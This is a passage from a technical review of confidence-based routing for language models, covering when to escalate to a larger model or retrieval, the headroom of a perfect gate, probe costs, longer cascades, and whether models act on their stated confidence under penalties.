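| What semantic entropy has to predict | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
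| The small model is wrong | 0.871 | 0.820 to 0.915 |
| Escalation fixes the answer | 0.734 | 0.668 to 0.799 |
| The large model is wrong | 0.639 | 0.570 to 0.709 |

Semantic entropy is worse at predicting whether escalation will help because the small model's answers disagree about as much on the 107 questions that neither model can answer as on the 50 that only the large model answers correctly.

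The score still improved routing. Using it to choose which 56% of the questions to escalate gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 43.5% when the same number were chosen at random. This 9.3-point gain was the largest at any escalation rate; the gain was 3.3 points when 17% of questions went to the large model and 2.3 points when 89% did. At escalation rates between about 37% and 89%, the cascade was also more accurate than the large model alone, because it kept some right answers that the large model would have replaced with wrong ones. At the best rate, 4.3% of the escalated answers went from right to wrong.

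These results fit Bouchard's formula closely. With accuracies of 37.2% and 48.4% and AUROCs of 0.871 and 0.639, the formula gives an average gain over random of 5.2 points. The gains that Pishehvar and colleagues report average about 5.3 points across escalation rates. Without its second term, the formula would give 8.7 points, so the difficulty that the two models share reduced the gate's gain by about 3.5 points.

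Semantic entropy's AUROC for predicting the small model's errors (0.871) is more reliable than its AUROC for predicting whether escalation would help (0.734). On a separate sample of 150 questions, the AUROC for errors was about the same (0.863), but the AUROC for whether escalation would help was only 0.648. It also fell to 0.682 on the original 250 questions when ten fresh answers were drawn for each.

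### Why the need for help peaks at middling difficulty

On easy questions both models are right, so escalation changes nothing. On very hard questions both are wrong, and escalation again changes nothing. The benefit is largest in between, where the question is too hard for the small model but not for the large one. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Difficulty | Small model right | Large model right | Average benefit |
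|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Middling | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Very hard | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A gate that sends the least confident answers first starts with the very hard questions, where the average benefit is 0.10, and reaches the moderately hard ones only if the budget allows. With a tight budget, a better rule would send the answers with middling confidence and keep both the most and least confident ones. No order-preserving recalibration can produce this rule, because the rule needs a map from confidence to benefit that rises and then falls.

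The GSM8K results are consistent with a peak but don't prove it. Pishehvar and colleagues measured difficulty by counting the calculation lines in the reference solution. This count predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.649 and the large model's with 0.633. Its AUROC for predicting whether escalation would help was 0.522, about chance. A peak would explain this, since AUROC is high only when the benefit tends to rise with difficulty. However, they also scored each question by how often escalation had corrected the answers to about eight other questions of similar difficulty. That method could have detected a peak, but its AUROC was 0.499. Counting lines may be too crude a measure of difficulty, or eight questions may be too few for a good estimate.

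In an earlier test on 100 synthetic arithmetic problems, the large model got only 36% right. None of the scores predicted the need for escalation much better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.53. Because both models failed on so many problems, high uncertainty mostly marked problems that the large model also got wrong.

Whether a question is beyond help also depends on the kind of help. In a small preliminary sample from PopQA, Mallen and colleagues' set of questions about obscure subjects, Pishehvar and colleagues found that both models were wrong on 72% of the questions. A larger model doesn't help much if it never learned the fact either, but retrieval might, because the fact may be in a document. An operator who sees low confidence on such questions should probably change the type of help rather than the threshold.

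### When confidence is enough

The threshold formula t = r − c, derived earlier, assumes that help is equally likely to succeed on every question. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, drop that assumption. If the small model is right on question x with probability p(x) and the large model with probability r(x), the best rule is to escalate when

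r(x) − p(x) > c

A threshold on p(x) alone does just as well if ranking the questions by p(x) gives the same order as ranking them by p(x) − r(x). This is true if r(x) is constant, as when the large model is always right. It can also be true if the large model does worse on questions that are hard for the small model, as long as r(x) falls by less than p(x). In the table above, the condition fails between middling and very hard questions, because p(x) falls by 0.35 and r(x) by 0.70.

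Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which confidence can fail, and demonstrate each with image classifiers:

- **The helper is a specialist.** They trained the second model on every dog picture in ImageNet but only a small fraction of the other pictures. A gate based on the first model's confidence also sent it pictures of other things, on which it did badly.
- **Some labels are random.** They gave training images from 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in another dataset random labels. Both models then do no better than guessing on those classes, so escalating them wastes the budget.
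- **The test data differ from the training data.** They made many classes rare in training and tested on equal numbers of each. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, and the smaller model's confidence did not show this.

When the second model had trained on all the pictures, and so was good at all of them, the simple confidence gate worked about as well as any other method tested.

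The specialist problem also arises outside such constructed cases. *EpiArb* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studied fast models that pick from a fixed list of answers, paired with a slower helper model that reasons step by step. On a test of email security, the fast model was right 76.2% of the time and the slow one only 52.5%. Escalating the least confident 20% of answers lowered accuracy to 74.8%, which was better than the roughly 71.5% expected from escalating at random but worse than not escalating at all.

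For retrieval, low confidence seems to be a fair but imperfect guide to benefit. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) found few questions that the model got wrong with high confidence and retrieval would have fixed. Most of the questions where retrieval changed the outcome had high uncertainty, but retrieval corrected some of those answers and made others wrong. Among questions where adding one passage changed whether the answer was right, Dong and colleagues found that low confidence separated the corrected answers from the newly wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. That range leaves out questions that retrieval could not fix. Sah and colleagues included such questions in their tests of commercial models and found that stated confidence predicted, with an AUROC of 0.628, whether retrieval would improve the answer.

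### Predicting the benefit directly

The obvious remedy is to train a predictor on benefit instead of correctness. Jitkrittum and colleagues run both models on questions with known answers and label the benefit of escalating each question as +1, 0 or −1. They then train a small network to predict this label from the first model's output probabilities, so the system can decide without running the second model. The system escalates when the predicted benefit exceeds the cost. In all three situations where confidence failed, this method gave higher accuracy at many escalation rates.

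The approach belongs to a field called learning to defer. A system uses records of its own performance and an expert's to learn when to pass a case to the expert, who may be a person. Chow's rule is the special case in which the expert is always right.

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of the two training targets. They fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the same training settings and gave both the question, the draft answer and the retrieved passages. One copy learned to predict whether the draft was right, and the other whether revising it would correct it, harm it or make no difference.

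| Search method | Accuracy, trained on correctness (%) | Accuracy, trained on benefit (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval (matches by meaning) | 54.23 | 54.91 | 0.68 |
| Keyword search | 55.74 | 55.96 | 0.23 |
| Keyword search with reranking | 58.51 | 58.84 | 0.33 |

Training on benefit was better on average for all three search methods, but only the difference for the first method was statistically significant across training runs. Predicting correctness gave 0.58 to 1.11 points more than revising every draft. Switching the target to benefit added much less than that with the two keyword searches, and slightly more with dense retrieval (0.68 points against 0.58). When both gates revised the same share of drafts, the advantage of training on benefit reached 1.4 to 3.1 points, usually at low shares. This makes sense because choosing fixable drafts matters most when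 the gate can send only a few for revision.

Bouchard compared correctness and benefit as training targets for escalation on the five benchmarks. With embeddings of the question and answer as input, predictors trained on correctness gave two-model cascades an average gain of 4.1 points over the best single model for the budget, and predictors trained on benefit gave 5.6. With token probabilities as input, the average gains were 5.3 and 5.6 points, respectively. The comparison is not exact, because Bouchard used a different type of regression for each target. More seriously, mean token entropy gave a gain of 5.5 points without any training.

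A benefit predictor needs information about the helper's chances of being right, and the model's confidence may contain little of it. *EpiArb* (Zhang and colleagues) trained a router to predict benefit from only three measures of the fast model's confidence. On three public datasets, the router's accuracy was within 0.6 points of a simple gate that used the gap between the top two options. Adding signals from inside the fast model raised the router's accuracy by 2.6 to 5.5 points. Jitkrittum and colleagues had anticipated the router's similarity to the gate. If nothing in the input predicts the second model's errors, the best guess for r(x) is a constant, and the trained rule becomes an ordinary confidence threshold.

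*EpiArb* also reports that the simple gap predicted errors better than one of its internal signals (AUROC 0.893 against 0.841) but predicted the benefit of escalation worse (0.903 against 0.957). This reversal doesn't establish that the two targets favour different scores, because the first pair of figures comes from validation questions and the second from test questions with a different mix of errors. On the validation questions, the simple gap was better at predicting benefit too, so the change of questions may explain the reversal.

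The information that best predicts whether retrieval will help is often available only after the search. When Kashani Motlagh and colleagues hid the retrieved passages from their benefit predictor, its gain over revising every draft fell from 1.10–1.33 points to 0.18–0.25. A predictor that needs the passages can prevent a bad revision but can't avoid the search. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, found that predictors using only the question and statistics about the document collection did not work at all. Trained predictors that also used the passages did much better. The best ones also used the model's answers, but once a system has answered both with and without retrieval, it has already done all the work a predictor could have saved. A predictor that used the model's internal state before the model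 wrote an answer closed much of the gap.

### What the labels cost

An operator can train a predictor of correctness by grading the model's own answers, but training a predictor of benefit also requires running the helper on every training question and grading the results. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues used about 135,000 training questions and another 15,000 for choosing thresholds, and had a 70-billion-parameter model grade the draft and the revision for each. Many of these labels carry little information. On the test questions, revision changed whether the answer was right in only 12% to 16% of cases, and the benefit was 0 in the rest.

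With fewer examples, a predictor can learn patterns that don't hold for new questions. Jitkrittum and colleagues saw this even in a small network with two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. They also prove an upper bound on how much less accurate a learned rule can be than the best possible one. At best, the part of this bound that comes from limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labelled questions, so halving that part takes at least sixteen times as many. The bound covers the worst case, so actual predictors may learn faster.

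Small tests can also make benefit predictors look better than they are. Pishehvar and colleagues describe a predictor trained on the small model's internal states, which raised the AUROC for the need to escalate from 0.733 to 0.895. The test set had only 26 arithmetic questions, so the rise in accuracy from 57.7% to 61.5% came from one more correct answer. The predictor was also selected from several versions.

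Benefit predictors may fail when the questions change. In *EpiArb*, routers trained on benefit labels reached at most 95.4% accuracy on 240 generated audit questions whose errors differed from those in the training data. The simple confidence gap also reached 95.4%. The paper's own method, which ranks questions by an internal signal and uses no benefit labels, reached 98.3%.

Changing the helper makes the benefit labels out of date, even if the model and the questions stay the same. With dense retrieval, Kashani Motlagh and colleagues got 53.7% accuracy by revising every draft and 49.1% by writing a fresh answer from the same passages. Choosing between the draft and the fresh answer reached 57.1%, while choosing between the draft and the revision reached 55.0%. The fresh answers were worse on average but corrected more of the wrong drafts, so a predictor trained on revisions would have learned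 the wrong labels for fresh answers. An operator can reduce relabeling by predicting the model's correctness and the helper's correctness separately, then subtracting the first from the second. Only the helper predictions then need new labels when the helper changes. In a matched test, separate predictions were 0.13 points more accurate on average than predicting rescue, harm or no change directly.

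## How much can any gate gain, and what does it cost to run?

If help almost never spoils a right answer, even a gate that makes the right decision on every question will be only slightly more accurate than seeking help every time, so a better self-knowledge score can't add much accuracy. A gate is more useful when the operator can't get help for every question. But obtaining the score takes time or money, and in several experiments it took more than the gate saved.

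### The headroom of a perfect gate

Headroom is how much a perfect gate would improve on the better of two simple policies, always seeking help and never seeking it. Dong and colleagues prove that headroom equals the smaller of the rescue and harm rates when there is no budget limit.

A perfect gate returns a right answer whenever either the closed-book answer or the answer with help is right. Compared with never seeking help, it gains every rescue. Compared with always seeking help, it avoids every harm. So

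accuracy of a perfect gate = closed-book accuracy + rescue rate = accuracy with help + harm rate

The perfect gate beats "never" by the rescue rate and "always" by the harm rate, so its gain over the better of the two is the smaller of those rates.

A gate can gain less when retrieval is better. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B answers 54.1% of questions correctly without retrieval. Five passages from a Wikipedia index change 14.7% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.2% from right to wrong, so always retrieving reaches only 55.5%. A perfect gate would reach about 69%, a gain of 13.2 points over always retrieving. Five passages from small pools, prepared for each question and usually containing the answer, change 33.7% from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong. Always retrieving then reaches 84.1%, and a perfect gate would add only 3.7 points.

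The same proof applies to escalation. In the GSM8K experiment of Pishehvar and colleagues, the harm rate of 8.8% was the smaller of the two rates, so the headroom was 8.8 points. Their best gate gained 4.4 points over always using the large model, half of what was possible. On a set of 96 synthetic arithmetic problems, the large model was 27 points more accurate than the small one, and there were only two problems that the small model got right and the large one got wrong. The headroom was therefore only 2.1 points, even though semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors on these problems well, with an AUROC of 0.83 in one run and 0.87 in another.

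A gate with no headroom to improve accuracy can still save money by leaving easy questions to the small model. The three cascades that Burleigh tested on student conversations cost 49% to 81% less than sending every decision to the large model, and their median response time was 61% to 82% shorter. The Gemini cascade saved the most money but lost some accuracy.

### A setting with almost no headroom

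Lee and colleagues tested whether a system for searching an organisation's documents could use a model's confidence to choose between a closed-book answer and retrieval. They set four criteria before the test, and the routing policy failed two of them, including the requirement to beat always retrieving.

The reason was mostly that a gate had little room to improve on always retrieving. The team measured the possible gain for four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 2,860 questions about scientific documents and encyclopedia articles. The models got only 5.8% to 8.1% of the questions right closed-book. The closed-book answer was right and the answer with retrieval wrong on only 5 to 14 questions, so a perfect gate could add less than half a percentage point. Retrieval alone reached 99.3% to 99.8% of a perfect gate's accuracy, and at least 92% under other definitions of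 a right answer.

The confidence scores had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.81, a range in which gates have been useful in other experiments. In this experiment, however, even the best threshold chosen with hindsight sent every question to retrieval.

The policy that Lee and colleagues specified, which they tried only with a Llama model, did much worse than that. When it could not decline to answer, it got 68.4% of the questions about scientific documents right, compared with 80.6% for always retrieving. When it could decline, it answered 81% of the questions and got 72.5% of those right. The policy compared the percentile rank of the model's confidence, minus a penalty, with the percentile rank of a score for the retrieved answer. Percentile ranks don't reflect how often each source is right, and retrieval was right about ten times as often as the model's own answers. Recalibrating both scores to probabilities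 would probably have corrected this by sending nearly every question to retrieval, but the policy still could not have beaten always retrieving by more than half a percentage point.

This result comes from a narrow setting. A language model wrote the questions from the same passages that the system later searched, so finding the right passage usually meant finding the answer. Fine-tuning the models on the documents raised their closed-book F1 by at most 0.03, so they could still answer few of the questions without retrieval. Closed-book accuracy was no higher on questions where the search failed to rank the right passage first, at 4% to 8%. The result is weak evidence about general-knowledge questions, many of which a model may answer correctly on its own but get wrong after a search.

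Lee and colleagues recommend measuring the headroom on a deployment's own questions before building a router. Measuring it requires only a graded sample of answers with and without help.

### Luck in the estimates, and headroom that routers miss

A headroom estimate based on one recorded answer per model can include luck. Suppose two models each have an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly. At least one recorded answer will be right 75% of the time, but a router that picks a model in advance will be right only 50% of the time.

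In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) sampled 30 answers per model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. Two of the three models were strong reasoning models that each got 96.1% of the answers right, and the third got 76.2%. Choosing the model with the best record on each problem gave 97.4%, or 1.27 points more than always using the best model. With one recorded answer per model, the estimated accuracy of a perfect router ranged from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which answer was kept. For one pair of models, the estimates varied by almost 3 points, although choosing between the two models for each problem could gain only 0.58 points. The 1.27-point gain may also be slightly too high, because Chen used the same 30 answers to choose the models and to score the choice.

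The headroom is only 1.27 points, but that is a third of the best model's errors. Stating it as a share of errors makes it easier to compare with *The Capability Frontier* (2026), which corrects its estimates for bias and finds that a perfect router would make 54% fewer errors, on average, than the best single model. In both studies, a router that could predict which model will be right would make fewer errors than the best single model.

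Existing routers achieve little of that possible gain. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routers on five benchmarks. The best router on each was 10.6 to 29.4 points less accurate than a perfect one, while the top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. Ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and more extensive fine-tuning together added 1.24 points. Luck explains only a small part of the gap. On one benchmark, 93% of the gap remained when each model was graded by the majority of ten answers.

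The routers seem to learn which models are good in general rather than which will answer a given question correctly. On the same benchmark, 14% of questions were answered correctly by at most three of the nine models, and these questions accounted for 65% of the gap. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need part of a model's answer as input, as well as the question. A cascade already has the small model's whole answer, though generating that answer adds to its running cost.

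### Where a retrieval gate gains

Dong and colleagues measured how much of the available gain a system can get by using a simple confidence score. They tested seven combinations of three datasets, two sizes of Qwen3 model and the two sources of passages described above, with about 2,000 questions in each. The third dataset, MS MARCO, consists of questions people typed into a search engine. The score was the average log-probability of the tokens in the closed-book answer. Depending on the score, the system kept that answer, read one passage or read five.

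Many studies compare a gate only with a system that reads many passages for every question. Dong and colleagues instead capped the average number of passages per question and compared the gate with the best simple policy under the same cap. A simple policy reads the same number of passages for every question or picks between two numbers at random. They chose the gates and simple policies using development questions and scored them on held-out ones.

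In the table, the rescue and harm rates are for five passages, and each gain is the gate's accuracy minus the best simple policy's.

| Setting | Rescue rate (%) | Harm rate (%) | Gain with a cap of half a passage (points) | Gain with a cap of two passages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pools | 33.7 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pools | 44.3 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| MS MARCO, 8B, pools | 18.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
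| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 14.7 | 13.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 16.9 | 8.4 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 9.2 | 15.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 12.3 | 12.5 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

With a cap averaging half a passage per question, the gate beat the best simple policy in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. In the pools, both policies read one passage for half the questions, but the gate picked the half in which the model was least confident. The gain on the TriviaQA pools is twice the headroom of 3.7 points. This is consistent with the proof, which compares a perfect gate with always retrieving. The cap rules out always retrieving, so here the gate is compared with a weaker policy.

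When the cap allows at least one passage per question, a gate can produce a large gain only by skipping harmful retrieval. The 8B model gained 4.8 to 5.1 points on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, where the gate skipped retrieval for 61% of questions at a cap of two passages. In the pools, where retrieval rarely did harm, the gain was at most 1.1 points.

High harm and rescue rates don't guarantee a gain. On Natural Questions with Wikipedia, the 8B model had 8.4 points of headroom, but the gate gained only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Retrieving five passages raised the model's accuracy there by 8.6 points on average, so skipping retrieval on random questions would have lowered accuracy. To gain, the gate had to skip more questions that retrieval would have harmed than questions it would have rescued.

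The 32B model's gain of 3.5 points on Natural Questions depends on how the team graded the answers. They counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer, and this model wrote longer answers when it had passages to read. Under exact match, which requires the answer to be the same as the reference answer, the gain was 0.6 points. The 8B model's gain on TriviaQA was about the same under either rule.

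Confidence was almost no help in deciding whether to read one passage or five. Low confidence separated rescues from harms with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74 for the first passage, but 0.44 to 0.58 for the step from one passage to five. Closed-book confidence measures what the model knows before it reads anything, so it is not surprising that it barely predicts whether the first passage was enough.

With a cap of two passages, a perfect choice between one and five would have beaten the best simple policy by 8.8 points on the Natural Questions pools and 6.5 on the MS MARCO pools. The search component's similarity scores predicted the benefit of further passages better in those two settings, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.61, but not in the others. A simpler option is to read two or three passages for every question. When Dong and colleagues allowed the simple policies to do this, those policies beat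 the gate by 1.3 points on the TriviaQA pools at a cap of two and by 2.1 points on the Natural Questions pools at a cap of three.

Recalibration cut the calibration error in the seven settings from 0.19–0.73 to 0.02–0.06 but changed none of the gates' decisions.

Labelled data mattered more. In the pools, with a cap of two passages, gates tuned on only 60 questions did 0.9 to 1.8 points worse than the best simple policy. Dong and colleagues also used samples of 400 labelled questions to look for the fastest policy that lost at most one point of accuracy. On TriviaQA with Wikipedia, 56% of the samples led to a policy that missed this target on the remaining questions. Requiring stronger evidence before accepting a policy reduced this to 10%.

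### What the probe costs

Counting passages leaves out the probe cost. To get the score, the model has to write a closed-book answer to every question, including those for which the system then retrieves. Let P be the time this takes, L the time needed to retrieve and read passages and answer from them, and s the share of questions for which the gate skips retrieval. The gate takes P + (1 − s)L per question on average, while always retrieving takes L. The gate is therefore faster only if

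s > P / L

On TriviaQA with Wikipedia, the 8B model takes 107 milliseconds to write a closed-book answer and 132 to retrieve one passage and answer from it. A gate that writes the closed-book answer before deciding whether to retrieve has to skip retrieval for 81% of questions before it saves any time over always retrieving. With five passages, retrieving and answering takes 201 milliseconds, and the gate has to skip only 53%. Across the seven settings, the break-even share was 73% to 96% for one passage and 39% to 67% for five. These shares are high because most of the time goes into generating tokens, and the model generates an answer with or without retrieval.

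Dong and colleagues then compared each gate with simple policies that took the same time:

| Setting | Closed-book probe (ms) | One passage (ms) | Five passages (ms) | Gain at equal time, cap of half a passage (points) | Gain at equal time, cap of two passages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pools | 107 | 146 | 276 | −6.1 | −3.0 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pools | 141 | 166 | 259 | −16.2 | −3.3 |
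| MS MARCO, 8B, pools | 185 | 196 | 275 | −6.2 | −0.4 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 107 | 132 | 201 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 141 | 166 | 240 | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 394 | 502 | 795 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 645 | 671 | 1,037 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

The largest gain from rationing, on the TriviaQA pools, became a loss once running time was counted. With a cap averaging half a passage per question, the gate reached about 73.4% accuracy in roughly 107 + 0.5 × 146 = 180 milliseconds. Reading one passage for every question takes 146 milliseconds and reaches 77.7%. Using the remaining 34 milliseconds to read five passages for about a quarter of the questions raises accuracy to about 79.4%.

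The gate kept its advantage in three Wikipedia settings, where it skipped retrieval for 60% to 86% of questions at a cap of two passages. For the 32B model on Natural Questions, that advantage still depends on the lenient grading.

These times come from a system that handles one question at a time. Processing questions in batches could make the probe relatively faster. If passages are scarce or expensive for another reason, such as a per-search fee, the gains from rationing them may still be worth the extra time. The pattern also appeared with commercial models, where the gates Sah and colleagues tested fetched fewer passages but used more tokens.

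A score that the model can produce before writing an answer, such as P(IK), would be faster, but the system would still have to generate a closed-book answer whenever it skips retrieval. If that answer takes time A and the score takes time p, the break-even share becomes p / (L − A). Suppose the score took 20 milliseconds on TriviaQA with Wikipedia. The gate would have to skip retrieval on 20/94, or 21%, of questions to save time over always reading five passages, but on 20/25, or 80%, to save time over always reading one. Even a fast score can't save much time when a closed-book answer takes almost as long as an answer with retrieval.

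### Scores that need several answers

Semantic entropy is a more expensive score because it requires several answers to every question. Pishehvar and colleagues work out when it can pay for itself in a cascade. Let one answer from the small model cost 1 unit and one from the large model cost γ. If the gate samples k answers and escalates a share r of the questions, it costs k + rγ per question, while always using the large model costs γ. The cascade is cheaper only if

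γ > k / (1 − r)

In their main GSM8K experiment, k was 10 and the most accurate gate escalated 56% of the questions. The cascade would break even only if the large model cost about 23 times as much as the small one (10/0.44). The large model had only about 12 times as many parameters, and the team used parameter count as a stand-in for cost. The cascade therefore cost 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per question, 39% more than using the large model every time. A high AUROC for detecting the small model's errors does not change this calculation.

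Sampling fewer answers solved the problem. In a new run, semantic entropy had almost the same AUROC for detecting errors with five answers (0.865) as with ten (0.862), though it fell to 0.791 with three. With k = 5, the gates that Pishehvar and colleagues report cost 9.8 to 11.6 units, compared with 12 for the large model alone:

| Answers sampled | Score | Share escalated (%) | Accuracy (%) | Cost (units) |
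|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Entropy and token probability | 70 | 50.0 | 11.4 |
| 5 | Entropy and token probability | 40 | 50.8 | 9.8 |
| 5 | Entropy | 55 | 52.0 | 11.6 |
| 10 | Entropy | 55 | 51.2 | 16.6 |
| None | Always use the large model | 100 | 48.4 | 12.0 |

With five sampled answers, the gates save a modest 3% to 18%, and their reported accuracy is probably optimistic because the team picked them using the same 250 questions it reports results on. The cheapest gate answers six more questions correctly than the large model. The cost figures also leave out the additional model that compares the meanings of the sampled answers.

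A cascade whose score needs only one answer per question can escalate many more questions and still save money. With k = 1 and γ = 12, it saves money as long as it escalates fewer than about 92% of questions. Decisions based on semantic entropy have to be much better than those based on token probability to justify generating the extra answers.

Pishehvar and colleagues also tried a score that needs no samples. They stored both models' results on 150 questions and predicted the outcome for a new question from the most similar stored ones. At the same escalation rate of 56%, this uses about 7 units per question. Producing the stored results took 3,300 units, which the savings over always using the large model would offset after 600 to 700 questions. But this score was much weaker than the sample-based one, with an AUROC of 0.607 for detecting the small model's errors and 0.570 for predicting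 whether escalation would help.

### Adding a third model

A longer cascade gives the operator more places to stop but makes hard questions more expensive, because every model up to the last one has to run. Bouchard measured the value of longer cascades by searching a pool of eight models for the best cascade at each of 500 budgets, using nine different scores. The search chose the models and thresholds on half of the questions, and Bouchard tested the result on the other half.

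At the best thresholds, the expected gain in accuracy per extra unit of cost is the same at every stage. If it were higher at one stage than at another, the operator could raise accuracy at the same total cost by escalating more questions at that stage and fewer at the other.

The table's first results column compares two-model cascades with the best single model the operator could afford. The ranges cover the nine scores. The last column uses simulated scores that depend only on whether the current model is right and have an AUROC of 0.9.

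| Benchmark | Gain from a second model (points) | Gain from allowing a third (points) | Gain from allowing a third, simulated scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.3 to 3.9 | −0.95 to 0.27 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA | 5.3 to 7.2 | −0.50 to 0.43 | 1.07 |
| MATH | 2.1 to 3.5 | −1.52 to −0.07 | 0.44 |
| SimpleQA | 6.2 to 8.2 | −2.24 to −0.02 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench | 4.7 to 7.3 | −0.21 to −0.01 | −0.07 |

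Two-model cascades gained 2.1 to 8.2 points. Allowing three, four or five models didn't help in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. Some of the losses come from overfitting, because searching over more models and thresholds gives more chances to pick a combination that worked by luck. But even when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, which removes that penalty, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

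In the simulations, score quality appears to limit how much adding models helps. With scores at an AUROC of 0.9, a third model was useful on four of the five benchmarks, while at 0.5 and 0.6 it lowered accuracy on all five. The gains disappeared when the scores still had an AUROC of 0.9 but mostly reflected difficulty that all the models shared. To benefit from a third model, an operator therefore needs a score that separates the current model's mistakes from questions that are hard for every model, and the nine scores tested did not do this well enough.

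### How many questions to pass on

The best share of questions to pass on depends on the task and the helper. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, studied this with models that judge whether a text contains a particular kind of error and give a probability for each of a fixed set of verdicts. They tested cascades that started with the strongest of three such models and passed its least confident verdicts, from 0% to 50% of the total, to weaker ones.

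For two kinds of factual error and for claims that conflict with a source text, accuracy peaked when the first model passed 20% to 30% of its verdicts to the helpers. The cascades were then 1.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than the strongest model alone. They also matched or beat GPT-6 Sol, a large general-purpose model, at 1% to 3% of its cost. Passing on more verdicts eventually lowered accuracy, as expected when the helpers are weaker overall and do better only where the first model is unsure. The team chose these shares on the same data they used to measure accuracy, but choosing them on separate data lowered accuracy by at most about half a point.

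For logical contradictions, the best cascade passed no texts to another model, while for claims that contradict known facts, the cascade gained 3.3 points. The quality of the confidence scores does not seem to explain the difference. Averaged over the five models in the study, confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70 in both categories. The models' mistakes overlapped most on logical contradictions. When the strongest model was paired with any one of the others, both were wrong on more than half of the texts that at least one of them misjudged. Liu and colleagues found that the other models did no better than the strongest on the texts where it was least sure, so passing those on could not help.

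## What happens when the model itself decides whether to seek help?

An external gate always acts on its score, but an agent often has no such gate. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and calls tools such as a search engine. At each step it generates either an answer or a tool call, and its confidence may have little effect on which one it generates.

A model that decides for itself whether to seek help can fail in three ways. It can misjudge its chances of being right, judge them well but not act on that estimate, or act on the estimate but ignore information in the prompt about how serious a mistake would be. An external gate can correct the last two problems, but it will also make bad decisions if the estimate is poor.

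### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models released in 2025. They told each model that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points and abstaining scored 0. They raised λ as high as 100 and recorded each model's stated confidence and its decision. Answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.50 for a penalty of 1, 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

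Average stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, which is reasonable because a penalty doesn't make a question harder. But the models also kept answering almost every question. Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if an external rule had applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence. The table gives average scores for penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has very hard expert questions, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. The scores are points divided by 1 + λ, so a model that is always wrong scores close to −1.

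| Model | HLE, own decisions | HLE, external rule | GPQA, own decisions | GPQA, external rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.853 | −0.169 | −0.289 | −0.019 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | 0.002 |

The external rule did much better for all ten models on both datasets. This shows that the models' own decisions did not account for the stated penalties, but it is weak evidence that their confidence was useful. Abstaining from every question scores 0, which beats the rule for every model on HLE and is at most 0.007 worse on GPQA. Most of the rule's gain could therefore come from abstaining more often rather than from choosing the right questions to answer.

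The remaining losses under the rule come from poor confidence estimates. Gemini 3 Flash had an average stated confidence of 0.89 on HLE and a calibration error of 0.50, so even a strict threshold let many wrong answers through. Underconfidence can also lower scores, as it did slightly for GPT-5-nano on grade-school mathematics, where the model was nearly always right but stated an average confidence of 0.81.

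The prompt's request for the model's "best answer" may have discouraged abstaining. Adding an instruction in a second version to use the confidence to decide, and to abstain when unsure, changed almost nothing.

### When stakes stay fixed

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. They offered models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families a series of nine contracts to write Python functions. A correct function earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could do half of them, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average. They ran 512 series.

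The models' decisions were consistent with their estimates, and a threshold on the stated chance of success correctly predicted nearly all of their decisions. The problem was that all the models' estimates remained overconfident, even after repeated failures.

The two studies are compatible. With equal stakes, the threshold for a profit-maximising model is 0.50, so a model that always uses roughly that threshold will look rational. Wang and colleagues also found that decisions were mostly consistent with confidence at penalties up to 5. The inconsistency appeared when the threshold should have changed. Barkan and colleagues never varied the stake, so they could not have seen this.

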